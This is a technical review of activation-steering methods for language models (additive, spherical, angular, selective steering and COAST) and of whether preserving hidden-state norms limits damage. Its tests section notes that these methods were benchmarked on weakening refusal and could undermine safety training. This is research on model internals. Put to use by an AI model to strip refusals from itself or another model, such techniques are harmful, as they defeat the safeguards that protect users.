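Even with the clamp in its experts and the change to its attention, gpt-oss-20b still has attention sinks and very large first-token activations, especially in its middle layers (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025). One hypothesis is that the learned number lets a head add nothing but does not let it add a constant vector. A head can add a nearly constant vector by attending to the first token, because it copies almost the same vector from there every time.

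The clamp's effect on safety is unknown because the clamp is part of the architecture and was active throughout OpenAI's safety tests. Those tests covered requests for disallowed content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Measuring the clamp's effect would require comparing the models' responses to the same prompts with the clamp active and with it loosened or removed. A model trained with the clamp might also fail without it for reasons unrelated to safety, as GPT-2 did when it lost every LayerNorm at once.

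## How does steering that preserves the norm work?

Researchers developed norm-preserving steering because additive steering, y = h + αs, turns short hidden states more than long ones. The problem is worst when steering at many layers. Vu and Nguyen (2025) found in *Angular Steering* that norms grow roughly exponentially with depth in six models, at rates that differ even within one model family. Adding 3s turns the toy hidden state (3, 4) by 19.4 degrees, but if the state has grown to (30, 40) some layers later, the same addition turns it by only 2.7 degrees, so each layer needs its own α.

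The effect on the norm varies as well. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the ratio of the new norm to the old one:

‖y‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + (2α⟨h, s⟩ + α²) / ‖h‖²)

With α = 3, the state (3, 4) grows by 44%. The state (−3, 4) has the same norm but points away from s, and it shrinks by 20%, to (0, 4).

Hidden-state norms vary less between tokens at the same layer than between layers. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes norms at a fixed layer as tightly concentrated across inputs, though first-token states are an exception, with very large norms. The common practice of scaling α to each layer's typical norm therefore solves much of the problem. Rotation avoids it because a 20-degree turn changes a vector's direction by the same amount whatever its norm.

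### Turning along the shortest arc

Spherical Steering treats the hidden state's direction as a point on a sphere and moves it along the shortest arc toward s. Let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be that direction, θ its angle from s, and t the fraction of the arc to cover. Then

y = ‖h‖ × [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ

At t = 0 the hidden state is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points exactly along s. Computer graphics programmers call this formula slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation.

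Take h = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and t = 0.5. The angle θ is 53.1 degrees, so both sines in the brackets are sin 26.6° = 0.447. Dividing by sin θ = 0.8 gives each vector a weight of 0.559:

0.559 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.559 × (1, 0) = (0.894, 0.447)

Multiplying by the original norm of 5 gives y = (4.47, 2.24). The norm is still 5, and the concept score has risen from 0.6 to 0.89. The longer state (6, 8) turns by the same 26.6 degrees and becomes (8.94, 4.47).

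You and colleagues don't use the same t for every token. A gate sets t from the token's concept score c. Their formula simplifies to

δ = −tanh(κc)

t = 0 if δ ≤ β, and otherwise t = a(δ − β) / (1 − β)

Here δ measures how far the hidden state leans away from s, κ controls how sharply δ responds, β is the value δ must exceed for steering to apply, and a is the maximum steering strength. With κ = 2, β = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the gate leaves the state (3, 4) unchanged because it already leans toward s. The state (−3, 4) has δ = 0.83 and t = 0.38, so steering rotates it by 48 degrees to (1.00, 4.90).

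In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the quality of free-form answers fell sharply without the gate once the steering strength passed 0.6, but held up with the gate even at full strength. Both versions preserve the norm, so preserving the norm doesn't explain the difference.

You et al. also checked whether the norm itself carries information about truthfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average norms after true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer. This supports the assumption that the hidden state's direction, rather than its norm, carries that information, but it doesn't show that changing the norm does harm.

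### Rotating in a fixed plane

Spherical Steering rotates each hidden state h in the plane that contains h and the steering direction s, so every token has its own plane. Vu and Nguyen object that this plane includes whatever else h expresses, so rotating within it could disturb unrelated content. Angular Steering instead uses one plane for all tokens and layers.

To build the plane, Vu and Nguyen compute a mean-difference direction at many points in the model. They use the one most similar, on average, to the others as the first axis, s. They then find the direction along which these candidates vary most (the first principal component). The second axis, b, is the part of that component perpendicular to s, scaled to length 1.

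Each hidden state splits into a part p inside the plane, with length ρ, and a remainder q outside it. To move the in-plane part to an angle φ from s, compute

y = q + ρ(cos φ · s + sin φ · b)

Showing the effect requires a third dimension. Let s = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 4, 12), which has norm 13. The in-plane part of h is (3, 4, 0), so ρ = 5. Rotating this part to 30 degrees from s changes h to (4.33, 2.5, 12). The norm is still 13 and the third entry is unchanged, but the concept score rises from 0.23 to 0.33.

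The fixed plane also limits how high steering can raise the concept score. The maximum is 0.38, reached at an angle of 0, where the result is (5, 0, 12). Rotating along the shortest arc could raise the score to 1.

An adaptive version rotates a hidden state only if its projection on s is positive, so it leaves the hidden states of some tokens unchanged, as the gate in Spherical Steering does.

Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen) also preserves a different norm from Spherical Steering (You and colleagues), which edits the running sum itself. Angular Steering edits the normalized copy that each attention or feed-forward part takes as input, so the running sum changes only through the updates those parts then add to it. Normalization has already removed each token's scale from this copy, although the learned gains still differ between layers. Adding a vector there would change the size of the layer's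 input, with no further normalization to correct it.

### Tests of Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen tested six chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at positions all around the circle. Refusal was the main test behavior for Angular Steering and for the two later methods described below. All three methods could weaken it, so people with access to a model's hidden states could use them to undermine its safety training. Angular Steering also shifted the emotional tone of answers gradually between happy and sad and between angry and calm.

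Adaptive Angular Steering mostly preserved accuracy on tinyBenchmarks, which measures general ability by reducing popular tests to 100 questions each. The six tests cover school science (ARC), exam subjects (MMLU), math word problems (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), ambiguous sentences (WinoGrande) and likely endings (HellaSwag). The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped on every test over part of the circle of steering angles. It lost some of its math points because correct answers were in the wrong format.

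The measure of coherence was the steered text's perplexity under the unsteered model. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models became unstable and often produced incoherent text, while the larger models stayed coherent. The adaptive rule brought perplexity closer to normal.

The most informative experiment compares rotation in the fixed plane with rotation in each token's own plane, which contains h and s. The table gives the mean perplexity over the full circle of rotation angles, with the highest value in brackets.

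| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Each token's own plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.58 | 2.93 (4.03) | 5.61 (56.74) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.56 | 2.12 (2.75) | 4.82 (33.46) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.25 | 3.21 (6.03) | 3.62 (12.96) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.99 | 8.77 (17.16) | 3.73 (33.73) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.94 | 9.39 (15.73) | 15.29 (62.18) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.23 | 2.19 (2.25) | 8.30 (35.08) |

Rotation in each token's own plane produced large spikes in every model, and Vu and Nguyen report frequent gibberish. Benchmark accuracy also fell at most positions. Both kinds of rotation keep the norm fixed, so a fixed norm was not enough to protect the model. (The low average for Llama-3.2-3B is no proof of good text, because repetitive text is easy to predict.)

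Vu and Nguyen present rotation in each token's own plane as a stand-in for older methods, since addition followed by rescaling also turns h within that plane. They also tested addition itself, with a coefficient tuned for each layer, and it steered all six models about as strongly as rotation did. Rotation was easier to tune because it needs only one angle. They did not report perplexity or benchmark accuracy for the tuned addition, so their results don't show whether it did more damage than rotation. Angular Steering slowed generation by less than 4%.

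### Choosing where to rotate

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, attribute the trouble with small models to steering at every layer, including layers where the concept has not yet emerged. Their method projects the two class means, m₊ and m₋, onto s and steers a layer only if the projections have opposite signs:

⟨m₊, s⟩ × ⟨m₋, s⟩ < 0

Whether the method steers a layer depends on which side of zero each class mean projects to, not only on how far apart the projections are. For example, it steers a layer where the means project to 2 and −1, but not one where they project to 5 and 1, even though the second gap is larger.

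At the chosen layers, Selective Steering turns the in-plane part by a fixed amount instead of moving it to a fixed position:

y = q + R(φ)p

where R(φ) is an ordinary rotation by the angle φ within the plane. For h = (3, 4, 12), turning by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3, 12). Angular Steering with a target of 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12). Both results have norm 13.

In Angular Steering, an angle of 0 rotates the in-plane part of h to point along s, which keeps the norm of h the same. For example, if the plane is the first two coordinates and s points along the first, (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12), and both vectors have norm 13. Dang and Ngo claim that the formula fails to preserve the norm in general, but their proof shows only that h changes. They expect an angle of 0 to leave h unchanged, prove that it doesn't unless the in-plane part already points along s, and wrongly conclude that the norm changes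 too.

The same holds for every angle. The remainder q is at right angles to the plane, and the new in-plane part still has length ρ, so

‖y‖² = ‖q‖² + ρ² = ‖h‖²

The formula therefore always preserves the norm, provided that s and b are unit vectors at right angles, as they are by construction.

This error also undermines the experiment that Dang and Ngo offer as evidence that the norm matters. They ran both formulas at the same layers with the same value of φ, which they chose because it worked best for their own formula. Angular Steering's formula had almost no effect on the target behavior, and they attributed this to its supposed change of norm. But φ sets the final angle in one formula and the amount of rotation in the other, so the two edits pointed hidden states in different directions.

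Angular Steering and Selective Steering also differ in a way that could affect coherence. Angular Steering moves every token's in-plane part to the same angle, which erases differences between tokens. At a target angle of 0, for example, (3, 4, 12) and (−4, 3, 12) both become (5, 0, 12). Selective Steering turns both by the same amount, so they stay distinct. It may therefore preserve information that Angular Steering destroys, although Dang and Ngo did not test this.

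### Tests of Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo compared Selective Steering with addition, ablation, and both versions of Angular Steering on eight chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Ablation removes a hidden state's whole projection on s, which shortens the state. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five tinyBenchmarks tests. For the methods with an adjustable angle, they used the angle that affected the target behavior most.

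| Model | Unsteered | Addition | Ablation | Angular | Adaptive Angular | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 | 8.2 | 37.0 | 8.2 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 43.4 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.2 | 8.4 | 55.2 | 14.0 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 0.2 | 66.2 | 0.2 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
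| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6 | 0.2 | 59.0 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 58.0 |

On the eighth model, Gemma-2-9B, addition and plain Angular Steering scored 0% on every test. Selective Steering scored 90% in science and 93% in math, the same as the unsteered model.

Selective Steering clearly does less damage than addition here, but it is hard to attribute the difference to preserving the norm. Plain Angular Steering also preserves the norm, yet it destroyed nearly as much ability as addition did, or more. Ablation kept most of the ability even though it changes the norm, but it steered the target behavior less strongly than Selective Steering in every model.

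The addition baseline is doubtful. Its accuracy is identical to plain Angular Steering's on all five tests for six of the eight models. That would be surprising for two independent edits and may mean that the baselines shared an implementation. Addition also failed to steer Gemma-2-9B at all in these tests, whereas Vu and Nguyen's tuned version steered that model as strongly as rotation did.

The coherence results are also mixed. Perplexity never exceeded Dang and Ngo's warning threshold of 2.0 under Selective Steering, but it often did under both versions of Angular Steering, especially in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of repeated 4-grams (runs of four words or tokens) was 82% with plain Angular Steering, 42% with the adaptive version and 2% with Selective Steering. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Selective Steering had the highest share of the five methods, 11%. Ablation produced less repetition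 than Selective Steering in five of the eight models.

Another experiment kept Selective Steering's formula and changed only the layers it was applied to. Every version preserved the norm, but the steering effect ranged from almost none to full strength, so the choice of layers matters a great deal.

### Minimizing side effects at a fixed angle

Many vectors have the same norm and the same concept score. In three dimensions, they form a circle around the concept direction s, like a line of latitude around a pole. The shortest arc leads to the nearest point on that circle, which may not be the least harmful one.

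Let h = (3, 4, 0), with s = (1, 0, 0) and a target concept score of 0.8. Rotating h along the shortest arc gives (4, 3, 0). Suppose the model also uses the direction f = (0.6, 0, 0.8) for an unrelated concept. The rotation raises the projection on f from 1.8 to 2.4, so it changes that concept too. The vector (4, 2.90, −0.75) has the same norm of 5 and the same concept score of 0.8, but its projection on f is still 1.8. It is slightly farther from h (1.66 instead of 1.41).

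Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, automate this choice with a method called COAST. Since nobody can list every concept a model uses, they take a sample of hidden states x from ordinary text as a stand-in. The method scales vectors to length 1, looks for the y that minimizes

J(y) = average over x of ⟨x, y − h⟩²

subject to ‖y‖ = 1 and ⟨y, s⟩ = γ, and then restores the original norm. A change along a direction that typical hidden states use heavily costs a lot, and a change along a rarely used direction costs little.

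COAST starts at the end of the shortest arc. It computes the direction in which J falls fastest, removes any part that would change the norm or the concept score, takes a small step along the line of latitude, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with infinitely small steps, this reaches the best possible point. If J weights all directions equally, the starting point is already optimal and COAST is identical to slerp.

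The method protects a direction according to how much the model uses it in the sample text, so a concept that rarely appears there gets little protection, even if it matters a great deal when it does appear. Choosing the sample text is therefore partly a safety decision.

Nguyen and colleagues compared COAST with addition, Angular Steering, slerp and no steering, testing four chat models on the six tinyBenchmarks tests. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than addition. Angular Steering preserved accuracy but often steered weakly, which is consistent with its restriction to a fixed plane.

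Against slerp, the differences were small. The table averages over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Accuracy, slerp | Accuracy, COAST | Perplexity, slerp | Perplexity, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | 5.67 | 5.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | 6.60 | 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | 2.15 | 2.15 |

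COAST and slerp differed in steering success by about two points at most. COAST did better in math on all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but most other differences were smaller, and neither method was consistently better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that overly large steps explain the cases where slerp did better.

Slerp also preserves the norm, so the small gap between slerp and COAST means most of COAST's advantage over addition comes from something those two methods share. This could be the fixed norm, or it could be that both steer to a chosen concept score, while addition adds the same vector to every token.

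In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy also fell as J rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. Each data point represented either addition or COAST at one strength. Stronger steering both raises J and lowers accuracy, so the strong correlation is unsurprising and doesn't show that J can be used to identify the safer of two equally strong edits. COAST generated text 0.9% to 4.0% more slowly than the unsteered model.

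### What these comparisons cannot show

None of these experiments changes only the norm. The rotation methods also differ from plain addition in which tokens they edit, how far they turn each one, which plane they use, which layers they steer, or several of these at once. Dang and Ngo compared each method at its best setting instead of comparing them all at equal strength, so a method could look safer or more harmful partly because it steered by a different amount.

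You et al. came closer to isolating the effect of preserving the norm by comparing rotation without its gate to addition at ten strengths. They measured damage by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states occupy. For the same loss of rank, rotation improved truthfulness scores more than addition did. However, the norm was still not the only difference, because the two methods also distribute their turning differently across states. A rotation that covers half the arc to s turns a state 120 degrees away by 60 degrees and a state 20 degrees away by 10, and addition does not follow this pattern.

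The gate has also complicated later work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used gated Spherical Steering to compare steering directions at an equal level of side effects on neutral text. For some directions, the gate opened wider on the task than on the neutral text, so the edit was larger than intended. The paper cautions that some of its rotation results therefore combine the effects of rotation and the gate, and it includes no run without the gate.

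A cleaner test uses addition to bring every token to the same concept score, then compares the results with and without restoring the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva ran this comparison, and they show that the restored version is exactly Spherical Steering with a target score for each token.

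## Is the fixed norm what protects the model?

Keeping the norm fixed doesn't seem to protect the model, and doing so is harmful when steering is strong. Aparin and Gaintseva steered hidden states to the same angle with and without restoring their norms. At moderate strength, restoring the norms made little difference. At high strength, it made models much worse at predicting ordinary text and less accurate on exam questions.

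They tested six chat models and one base model from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single layer, three quarters of the way through the model. They used four datasets covering three concepts, with TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB film reviews for sentiment, and CivilComments online comments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they computed a mean-difference direction s from 256 pairs of completions and used it for every steering rule.

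The task score was multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA and the share of positive or non-toxic continuations on the other datasets. To measure damage, Aparin and Gaintseva computed each steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided it by the unsteered model's. They also tested accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

The table applies their six rules to two toy states of norm 5. The state (0, 5) is perpendicular to s, and (3, 4) already points partly along s. The settings are chosen to bring (0, 5) to a concept score of 0.7.

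| Rule | From (0, 5) | From (3, 4) | Keeps the norm? | Same score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of 4.9s | (4.90, 5) | (7.90, 4) | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | (3.50, 3.57) | (4.46, 2.26) | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | (4.90, 5) | (3.92, 4) | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target | (3.50, 3.57) | (3.50, 3.57) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed turn of 44.4 degrees | (3.50, 3.57) | (4.94, 0.76) | Yes | No |
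| Scaled rotation, norm × 1.2 | (4.20, 4.28) | (4.20, 4.28) | No | Yes |

Matched addition computes a separate α for each token. For a state with norm r and concept score c, the amount that reaches the target γ is

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Rotation to a target is Spherical Steering without You et al.'s gate, so it edits every token. Plain addition, rescaled addition and the fixed turn each use one setting for all tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted each setting until the mean concept score reached the target.

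### How much do norms vary?

If all hidden states at a layer had the same norm, restoring it would only require rescaling to that known value. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the norms vary at the steered layer, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The table gives averages over ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific papers.

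| Model | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.4% | 365.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 140.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 126.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 15.7% | 149.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13.7% | 220.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 478.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 99.6% | 52.7% |

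The huge figures for all prompt tokens come largely from the first token. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, its norm is about 14 times that of typical later tokens, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026). If 49 tokens all had the same norm, adding one token with 14 times that norm would produce a variation of 144%.

Other measurements also show that norms vary little at the last token. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili and colleagues measured variation of 2.5% to 7.3% in their four main models, using 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Across eight models, variation never exceeded 14.6% after the first three layers.

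The results for Gemma 2 are hard to reconcile. On TruthfulQA, Aparin and Gaintseva found a variation of 51.5% in Gemma-2-9B-it, while Dalili and colleagues found at most 12.8% in any layer of Gemma-2-2B. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the high figure to Gemma's architecture, which also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the hidden state. But the smaller Gemma 2 model has the same design, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. The two measurements also differ in model size and in whether the text ended with a prompt or an answer.

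In theory, hidden-state norms should vary little, because the norm of a vector with d roughly independent entries stays close to its average, and its relative variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that hidden states follow this rule, but the Llama models in the table don't. From the 1-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model, d grows from 2,048 to 8,192, which should halve the variation, yet it rises from 6.0% to 8.8%. The rule therefore can't replace measuring the norms in each model.

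### What does the norm encode?

The norm could carry information even though it varies little. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from hidden states. One probe received the raw state, another the state scaled to length 1, and a third only the norm.

Scaling hidden states to length 1 barely changed the probe's accuracy, which stayed within 0.9 points of its accuracy on the raw state in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 81.6% with the raw state, 81.1% with the scaled state and 53.8% with the norm alone. Across all combinations, the norm alone gave between 45.2% and 57.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. The result also held in Gemma, whose norms vary, although even the raw-state probe reached only 57.6% there on TruthfulQA.

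These probes support the assumption behind rotation, that direction carries the concept, but they can't rule out that the model uses the norm. A linear probe on the norm alone can only set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made some states unusually long and others unusually short. The norm could also affect how the model processes a concept without encoding that concept.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) found that a probe given only the norm of Pythia-410M's hidden states identified a word's part of speech 29.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a probe given only the direction and 16.7% for guessing. They then changed either the norm or the direction of every token's hidden state at eight consecutive layers, moving the state the same distance in both cases. For example, moving a state of norm 20 by a distance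 of 5 means either multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or turning it 14.4 degrees toward a random direction.

Changing the norm of the hidden states hurt the model's grammar more than changing their direction did. Its accuracy at preferring "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs" fell from 89.5% to 69.1% with the norm changed, but only to 87.9% with the direction changed. Changing the direction hurt text prediction more, raising the loss by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for changing the norm. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes how deeply a word is nested in its sentence. This explanation has weak support, because the correlation they report is 0.14, which means nesting accounts for only about 2% of the variation in norms.

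It is unclear how far this carries over to current models. Pythia uses LayerNorm, while TinyLlama and all the models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested use RMSNorm. In TinyLlama, small changes to the norm raised the loss about five times as much as small changes in direction did. One model isn't enough to show that RMSNorm is the cause. But near-chance probe accuracy doesn't show that the norm has no effect on a Llama or Qwen model.

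### The same angle at two norms

Matched addition turns each hidden state to exactly the same direction as rotation to a target does, so any difference between the two methods comes from the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva found little difference at low target scores. At high ones, rotation led to much higher perplexity than addition and usually lower MMLU accuracy, while task scores were similar on average.

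The geometry is simple when the original state is perpendicular to s. Rotating (0, 5) to a score of 0.7 gives (3.50, 3.57). The part that points along s has to fit inside the old norm, so the original content shrinks from 5 to 3.57, or 71% of its size. Matched addition gives (4.90, 5), which leaves the original content whole and raises the norm to 7, an increase of 40%. In general, matched addition multiplies the norm by

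√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

For perpendicular states, this is an increase of 0.5% at a target of 0.1, 5% at 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. The two rules therefore make almost the same edit unless the target is high.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the norm more directly with scaled rotation, holding the angle fixed and multiplying the norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets, and the change in task score in percentage points.

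| Target score | Perplexity, norm × 0.9 | × 1 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | Task change, × 1 | Task change, × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a target of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity of the four scales in every run. Task scores differed by at most 2.5 points across the scales. Strong steering degraded the 70-billion-parameter model more, but the scales ranked in the same order. Its perplexity was 453 times normal at the original norm and 282 times normal with the 20% increase.

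At a target of 0.7, fixing the norm lowers perplexity by a factor of 1.8, from 152 times the model's normal level to 84 times. The corresponding increases in loss are 5.0 and 4.4, so the model has largely lost its ability to predict text in both cases. The task score also improved less at 0.7 than at 0.3. A target of 0.3 gave most of the available benefit and raised perplexity 1.7-fold. Fixing the norm made almost no difference there, and it mattered most at settings that few people would want to use.

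### Why would a longer state do less damage?

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that the norm limits how much a hidden state can represent. In their account, if a strongly steered state has to keep its old norm, the steered concept leaves less room for everything else the model needs. A longer vector would have room for both.

The fixed norm can't literally be what protects the model, because RMSNorm removes the norm from every later layer's input. It turns both (3.50, 3.57) and (4.90, 5) into (0.99, 1.01), so the concept makes up the same share of the next layer's input in both cases.

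The two states differ only in the running sum, so the norm can only matter when the model adds later updates. Normally an update of length 2 would be 40% as long as the original content of (0, 5). Rotation shrinks that content to about 0.7 of its length, which makes the same update 56% as long, so later updates count for 40% more than they should. Raising the norm of the rotated state by 20% reduces that excess to 17%. Matched addition keeps the usual ratio between updates and original content.

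This account fits the idea of limited capacity if "capacity" means the weight of the original content in the sum. It also suggests which norm should work best. To restore the usual balance for perpendicular states, the norm would have to rise by the same amounts as under matched addition: hardly at all at a target of 0.1, 5% at 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. The best scales in the sweep roughly follow this pattern. At 0.1 an increase only made perplexity worse, at 0.3 it barely helped, and at 0.5 and 0.7 the largest increase was best. But the sweep ended at 20%, so it didn't test whether perplexity at 0.7 would be lowest near 40%.

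Another possibility is that the later updates are faulty. The layers after the edit receive a distorted state, so they may add errors, which a larger norm would dilute. Both explanations depend on the size of the updates relative to the state. A sweep up to twice the original norm could help separate them. If restoring the balance matters more, perplexity should start rising again soon after 40%, but if dilution matters more, it should keep falling for longer. Perplexity must eventually rise in either case, because a very large norm would make the updates from all the remaining layers negligible.

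Evidence from unedited models fits the idea that this balance matters late in the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds relative to the running sum. This ratio drops sharply around the middle and grows again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changes what later layers compute, but it affects the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. Aparin and Gaintseva steered this model at layer 60 of 80, so changing the weight of the remaining updates there would probably affect the prediction mainly through the final sum, and less by changing what the layers in between compute.

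At high steering strength, restoring the norm made the output worse, even though it lets later layers change the steered state more, which might have helped them correct it.

### Why did rescaling plain addition change so little?

Aparin and Gaintseva found that plain and rescaled addition had similar task scores and perplexity at most targets, although by the same reasoning, restoring the norm after plain addition should also do harm. At a score of 0.7, plain addition lengthens a perpendicular state by 40%, and rescaling then shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. For the state (0, 5), the vectors before and after rescaling are the same ones that matched addition and rotation produce.

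They conclude that restoring the norm doesn't reliably provide stability on its own, and that the spread of concept scores across tokens also matters. They identify how the rules differ but don't explain why restoring the norm hurts in one case and not in the other.

Ordinary tokens don't explain much of the protection. Suppose plain addition brings a perpendicular state of average norm to a score of 0.7. A state 15% longer would reach 0.65 and one 15% shorter would reach 0.76, so the result is close to giving each of them exactly 0.7.

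If the first token's norm is 14 times the average, the same addition turns it by only 4 degrees and leaves its vector almost intact, with or without rescaling. But rotation to a target of 0.7 turns it by about 44 degrees if it starts out perpendicular. Such a large turn could be serious, because attention sinks depend on this token's nearly constant vector, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). A rule that moves every token to the same score, or turns every token by the same angle, would disrupt that vector.

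This could explain why rotation did more damage than rescaled addition although both preserve the norm. It could also help explain why the fixed turn had much higher perplexity than rescaled addition at high targets. The fixed turn also moves states too far when they already lean toward s, as the table of rules shows. It reduces the second entry of (3, 4) from 4 to 0.76, while rescaled addition reduces it to 2.26.

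But the first token can't explain why matched addition did better than rotation, because both turn it equally far. The weight of later updates on ordinary tokens still explains that difference better. That leaves the question of why the same effect doesn't show up with plain addition.

The norm may matter only once a state is badly distorted. In the sweep, a 20% increase in the norm changed perplexity by about 1% at a target of 0.3, 22% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.7. If plain addition does less damage, restoring the norm would add less too. The effect may also look smaller because Aparin and Gaintseva report the gap between plain and rescaled addition as a difference between two perplexity ratios, so the same proportional change gives a smaller gap when both ratios are low. For example, 152 is about 1.8 times 84 and 2.7 is 1.8 times 1.5, but the first difference is 68 and the second is 1.2.

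No one has tested any of this directly yet. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unedited would show how much of the damage comes from editing that token. Applying the four norm scales after plain addition would show whether the norm matters for that rule.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used one random seed and two splits of the data, so it gives little evidence of how much the results would vary if it were repeated. A set of 300 MMLU questions is too small to detect a loss of a few points. Seven models, four datasets and two splits also make 56 runs, but Aparin and Gaintseva's tally of the best norm scale is out of 70.

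Steering at one layer doesn't show what happens when an experimenter edits many layers, as Angular Steering does, because small changes to the norm could accumulate. Rescaling at one layer was nearly harmless at a target of 0.1, but rescaling at eight layers by roughly 25% doubled the perplexity of Pythia-410M in Vardhan and Teja's experiment.

Both damage and the intended effects of steering can also raise perplexity on Wikipedia. A model steered to write cheerfully should assign lower probability to neutral encyclopedia text, even if the model is undamaged. That can't explain a 152-fold increase, but it could explain part of the 1.7-fold increase at a target of 0.3. The datasets cover truthfulness and toxicity, but the experiment didn't test whether the chat models still refused harmful requests.

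A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the norm and the concept score together don't determine the damage. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed and turned the rest of the state, the part perpendicular to s, by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23%. Turning toward the directions along which hidden states vary most raised it by 32% to 43%, compared with 15% to 21% for random directions. This supports COAST's aim of sparing heavily used directions, but the evidence comes from only eight combinations of model, dataset and type of direction.

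### Do other methods show a benefit?

Papers that credit the fixed norm with protecting the model haven't isolated its effect. Dang and Ngo call a fixed norm essential for effective steering and say that the Angular Steering formula in their comparison doesn't keep it fixed. But that formula only rotates one part of the hidden state and leaves the rest unchanged. This can't change the norm, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of fixing it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a consistent benefit from a "fluency preservation" setting that restores the norm after addition and also penalizes repeating earlier tokens. The experiment seems to have switched both on and off together, so the penalty alone could have made the text more fluent.

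The results from Dalili and colleagues point the other way. In one test, they steered four models to be less toxic. On Qwen2.5-7B, plain addition lowered the toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.119 and raised perplexity from 22 to 28. Spherical Steering, which preserves the norm, lowered toxicity slightly less, to 0.129, and raised perplexity to 68. On Falcon-7B, addition had higher perplexity than Spherical Steering, 76 compared with 22, but it also reduced toxicity much more, so the two edits were not equally strong.

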